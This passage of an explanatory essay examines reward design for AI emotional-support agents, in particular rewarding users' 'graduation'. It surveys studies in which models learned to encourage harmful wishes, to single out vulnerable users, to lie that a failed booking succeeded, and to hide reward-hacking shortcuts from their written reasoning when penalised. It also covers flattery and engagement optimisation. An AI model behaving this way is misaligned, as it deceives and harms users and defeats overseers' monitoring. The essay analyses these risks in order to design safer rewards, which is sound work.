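- It could discourage return, perhaps by describing another visit as a step backwards, so that somebody who is struggling in week seven stays silent.
- It could give its effort to easy cases and neglect people whose scores are unlikely to become healthy in time.

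Human versions of some of these five have appeared in the clinics and schools that were paid for successful exits. For agents, all five are inferences, because nobody seems to have published an experiment in which developers rewarded a support agent for users leaving. The evidence has to come from models trained on other kinds of feedback.

### What models have learned from user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest to therapy. It used simulated users and a small language model that already had safety training. In one setting, users told the model about a harmful wish, such as taking drugs, and approved when it encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged them and offered advice on how to carry out the wish.

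The researchers then limited this response to 2% of users. The model learned to identify them from cues in their background and gave harmful replies only to them, while treating nearly everyone else well. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored no worse than before training. A policy that drove away only the users most likely to leave quietly could be just as hard to spot in a service's averages.

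In another setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users disliked hearing about errors, so it learned to lie that the booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but it also led the model to avoid bad ratings in a less obvious way, by talking users out of booking at all. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

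The model's written reasoning almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. An agent that learned to end support early might likewise write a persuasive argument that this promotes the user's independence, but a reviewer would learn little from it about why training had favoured the behaviour.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and programmed some of them to approve of harm, so their experiments show what training can do with such feedback but not how often real users give it. The conversations were also short. When the researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, it became unstable and the harm didn't clearly increase. A reward for graduation would arrive weeks after most of the conversation, so an agent trained with similar methods might not learn to exploit it, or might not learn anything useful from it. Williams and colleagues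 expect manipulation to become more effective as long-range training improves.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on feedback from real users. The reward included the predicted chance that a user would put a heart on a reply, which users did for about 0.1% of messages. A version with a moderate weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than a version without, and a version with a heavy weight received 28% more. Both scored lower on helpfulness and safety. The heavily weighted version lost more helpfulness, and its tone became noticeably more bubbly.

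People often left a heart when a conversation was ending warmly. When Han and colleagues optimised too strongly for hearts, models began to repeat lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". This is the closest example of an agent learning to say goodbye for a reward, although the reward was for hearts and the model didn't stop helping anyone. Rewarding an agent when users go silent would encourage farewells more directly.

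The same study contains a version of the trap in the two-policy example. Across ten earlier models, the predicted hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the real change in hearts. But the developers hadn't trained any of those models directly for hearts. The correlation showed that the predictor worked on ordinary models, but it gives less assurance about models trained to raise the predicted number of hearts. Han and colleagues recommend using the predictor to block bad releases only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

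Penalties can fail in a similar way to filters. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to pass the grading without doing the task properly. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

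Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety card about a small run, separate from any production model. Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. In a comparable run without the pressure on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. Someone who read only the reasoning from the penalised run would have thought the problem was shrinking. If a support service penalised phrases such as "you don't need me any more", the phrases might disappear while the cold replies remained.

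Evidence about neglecting difficult users is thinner. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) infers the priorities of deployed chatbots from their conversations. In an exploratory comparison, GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions of users at high psychological risk. That could be neglect, or it could be caution about probing someone in distress. Here is how far the observations go towards each route to policy B:

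| Route | Closest behaviour observed | What is still inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Ending support early | Repeated goodbyes that attracted hearts | That an agent would stop helping someone who needs it |
| Becoming less pleasant | None, since training for approval made models warmer | All of it |
| Steering the last questionnaire | Lying about a booking to win approval | That this would extend to symptom scores |
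| Discouraging return | Talking users out of a booking that would fail | That this would happen over weeks |
| Favouring easy cases | Different treatment of 2% of users; fewer questions for people at high risk | That a reward for exits would cause it |

### The opposite reward

Developers already train some chatbots to keep people talking. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement, and one signal Meta used to choose training examples was the predicted chance that a user would write again within ten minutes. In week-long tests with real users, seven of eight new models increased engagement, and the best raised engagement depth by 19.4%. The eighth didn't increase engagement, although the team had selected it for release through the same process as the others.

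This reward would count Marta's graduation as a loss. The tests lasted only seven days, so they can't show whether anybody came to depend on the characters, but they do show that developers can successfully train for continued use.

Rewarding long conversations might also encourage romantic messages and misleading claims about sentience. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations continued for more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. When the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer. People already attached to a chatbot probably write more, so these messages may not have caused the extra length. But an algorithm that rewards long conversations would favour the messages either way.

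Rewarding approval has a related problem. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, and that flattering replies increased users' trust in the AI and their reliance on it. Training may be part of the cause. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards replies that people prefer, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how flaws in those preferences can lead a model to favour agreement over accuracy. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising models for well-being, adds that such ratings teach models to confuse comforting people with endorsing what they believe. Joel might give top marks to an agent that agreed he should avoid the bus, even though avoiding it could keep his panic going.

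OpenAI's statement *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) puts less weight on time spent than on "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It adds that in many cases "less time in the product is a sign it worked", which is close to the idea of e-attainment.

But OpenAI also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness, and expects those it helps to subscribe "for the long haul". The two aims can fit together for a general assistant, because someone who used it to prepare for a difficult meeting may come back the next week for help understanding a blood test. They fit less well for an agent that helps with panic attacks, because someone who returns every day with the same fear may find it useful and still be no closer to managing without it.

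The statement also describes what OpenAI measures and cares about, but it gives no reward formula and doesn't explain how the company finds out whether people did what they came for. It acknowledges that an earlier update made the model too agreeable. OpenAI withdrew that update and changed how it uses feedback, and it was working on measures of long-term usefulness.

### Training for what users can do themselves

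Agents built for emotional support are mostly designed to improve how people feel by the end of a chat. In *RLVER* (2025), a program plays the user and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100 after every reply. The agent's reward is the final score divided by 100. An agent that calmed a user down would earn the same reward whether or not the user could calm down without it the next time.

In *Beyond Feeling Better* (July 2026), Wang, Young and colleagues proposed a different aim, capability-sustaining emotional dialogue. They want agents to comfort people and also protect or strengthen four abilities: regulating emotions, coping with problems, making their own decisions and staying connected to others. They warn of a "comfort trap", in which an agent helps in the moment while these abilities weaken.

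In a sample of 91 papers, 60 built or evaluated a system. Of those, 57 aimed at relief, two aimed at both relief and capability, and one aimed at the capability of peer counsellors. None of the 91 measured whether users had become more capable, and none followed them over the long term, though 21 covered more than one session. AI models coded the papers from titles and abstracts alone, so they could have missed a measure that appears only in the full text, but a few such misses would hardly change the overall result.

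The proposed training objective adds up four kinds of quality, each with its own weight, and sets limits that the agent must respect:

maximise *J* = *w*₁*J*(reply) + *w*₂*J*(conversation) + *w*₃*J*(long term) + *w*₄*J*(ending)

subject to: dependence ≤ *δ*, autonomy ≥ *α*, change in social connection ≥ *σ*

The reply term covers qualities such as empathy and honesty, and the conversation term covers how much a session increases the user's sense of control and readiness to cope. The long-term term measures the four abilities across sessions and increases when people do better under stress than expected. The ending term covers shutdowns and model changes, including how much warning people get. Autonomy is the share of personal decisions in which the user chose to take the agent's guidance, set its direction and judged the result.

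Wang and colleagues also prove that the first two terms can't replace the third. Two agents could hold observably identical conversations and get identical end-of-session ratings, while one agent's users later become more able to cope and the other's become less able. No number of these ratings could distinguish the two agents. Marta and Joel's usage logs have the same limitation.

For training, the limits become penalties. The part for dependence is:

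−*λ* × (dependence − *δ*)

Here *λ* sets the size of the penalty for exceeding the limit. If developers keep *λ* fixed above zero, the agent keeps earning reward as dependence falls further below *δ*, so it is again rewarded for driving people away. A common solution is to adjust *λ* during training and let it fall to zero once the agent is safely within the limit.

### How driving someone away looks like independence

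The dependence measure is the share of a person's coping episodes that go to the agent:

dependence = episodes taken to the agent / (episodes taken to the agent + handled alone + handled with other people)

Suppose Joel has ten panic attacks a month. This table gives his current month and two possible later ones:

| | With the agent | Alone | With other people | Not handled | Dependence | Handled without the agent |
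|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 60% | 4 |
| After learning to cope | 1 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 10% | 9 |
| After the agent drives him away | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0% | 4 |

Scoring by dependence alone gives the worst outcome the best score. Counting the six unhandled attacks as "handled alone" wouldn't fix this, because 0 out of 10 is still zero. The score would also be zero if Joel took those six attacks to a different chatbot. Only the last column separates learning from being driven away, and a service can fill it in only by asking what happens outside the app.

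Wang and colleagues are aware of much of this, and they want researchers to read the dependence measure together with changes in capability and access to human support, collect data during periods of non-use, and report who drops out. Reporting who drops out matters because a service that averages dependence only among its remaining users can lower the average by losing the people who relied on it most. The paper is a proposal, and they haven't yet trained an agent this way. Its limits would also need to differ between people, since somebody whose friends are asleep at three in the morning may have good reason to use an agent then.

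### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to reward the outcome itself, measured outside the app months later. If researchers asked users how they had handled their last panic attack, policy A would earn 30 points and policy B 15, which ranks them correctly. But this method needs a lot of data. By the usual standards for a trial, distinguishing a 30% graduation rate from a 15% one takes about 158 answers per policy, and distinguishing 30% from 27% takes about 4,750.

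Training involves many small adjustments, and Han and colleagues' runs took roughly 10,000 steps. Outcomes that take six months to arrive are far too slow to guide each step, though they could help a team choose between two finished agents. The team would also struggle to tell which of a user's hundreds of messages had led to the outcome.

One way to avoid the wait is to simulate the outcome. *RLHS* (2025) compares a model trained on immediate feedback with one trained on feedback given after a simulation has shown what happened next. This method suits advice with foreseeable results better than it suits support for panic. A simulation of Joel six months from now is only as good as the program's assumptions about how people learn to cope, and an agent could learn to satisfy those assumptions without helping Joel.

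Random audits are cheaper because the service checks only some of the points. Suppose it traces a fraction *q* of the users who earned one, and takes away *P* points for each who turns out not to have graduated. The expected rewards become:

policy A: 31 − 7*qP*

policy B: 45 − 33*qP*

Policy A scores higher when *qP* is above 14/26, or about 0.54. If the service checks one user in ten, the penalty must therefore be more than 5.4 points, or about 9 points if the service reaches only 60% of the users it tries to check.

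With a penalty that large, wrongly marking one real graduate as struggling would cancel nine successes, so training might produce an agent that discourages users from leaving because any departure risks a penalty. To avoid penalties, the agent might also learn to influence what people tell the auditor. For both reasons, someone other than the agent should run the audit, and the agent shouldn't be able to predict who will get a call.

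With a limit on dependence, the agent isn't rewarded when users leave, so it gains nothing by pushing away someone who is already within the limit. But the service has to choose the limit and regularly ask users about their lives outside the app, which some will find intrusive. Wang and colleagues want users to be able to see and adjust these limits. That seems right, though a user who is very attached to an agent may set the limit too high to have any effect.

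The easiest change is to remove the penalty for return visits. If the service measured coping on a fixed date, regardless of how often people had opened the app, the agent would gain nothing from discouraging a visit like Marta's before her flight. But it also wouldn't be penalized for keeping people coming back every night, so this change needs to be paired with a limit on dependence or a direct measure of coping.

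Letting users set their own goals also helps keep the service from rewarding something they never wanted. However, an agent rewarded when users meet their goals could nudge them towards easy ones, which is another reason to record the goal at sign-up, before the first conversation. Goals change too. Someone who came for panic attacks may discover in week three that grief is the bigger problem, and a reward tied to the original goal would give the agent an incentive to steer the conversation away from grief.

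The last option is to measure graduation without training on it. Developers would train the agent on the quality of its help, such as whether it teaches a technique clearly and lets the user try first, and keep graduation as an independent check. The Google example supports this, since pressure on the visible sign made it less informative. The drawback is that the agent isn't rewarded directly for graduation, and "quality of help" is also a proxy, since raters could mistake warmth for quality.

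This is probably the safest arrangement for now, with a limit on dependence and a traced sample of leavers. It doesn't fully escape Goodhart's law, because a team that releases the version with the best graduation figure is still selecting on that figure. With ten equally good versions, the winner would look about four points better than it is. The team can correct for that by tracing a new group of the winner's users before publishing the figure.
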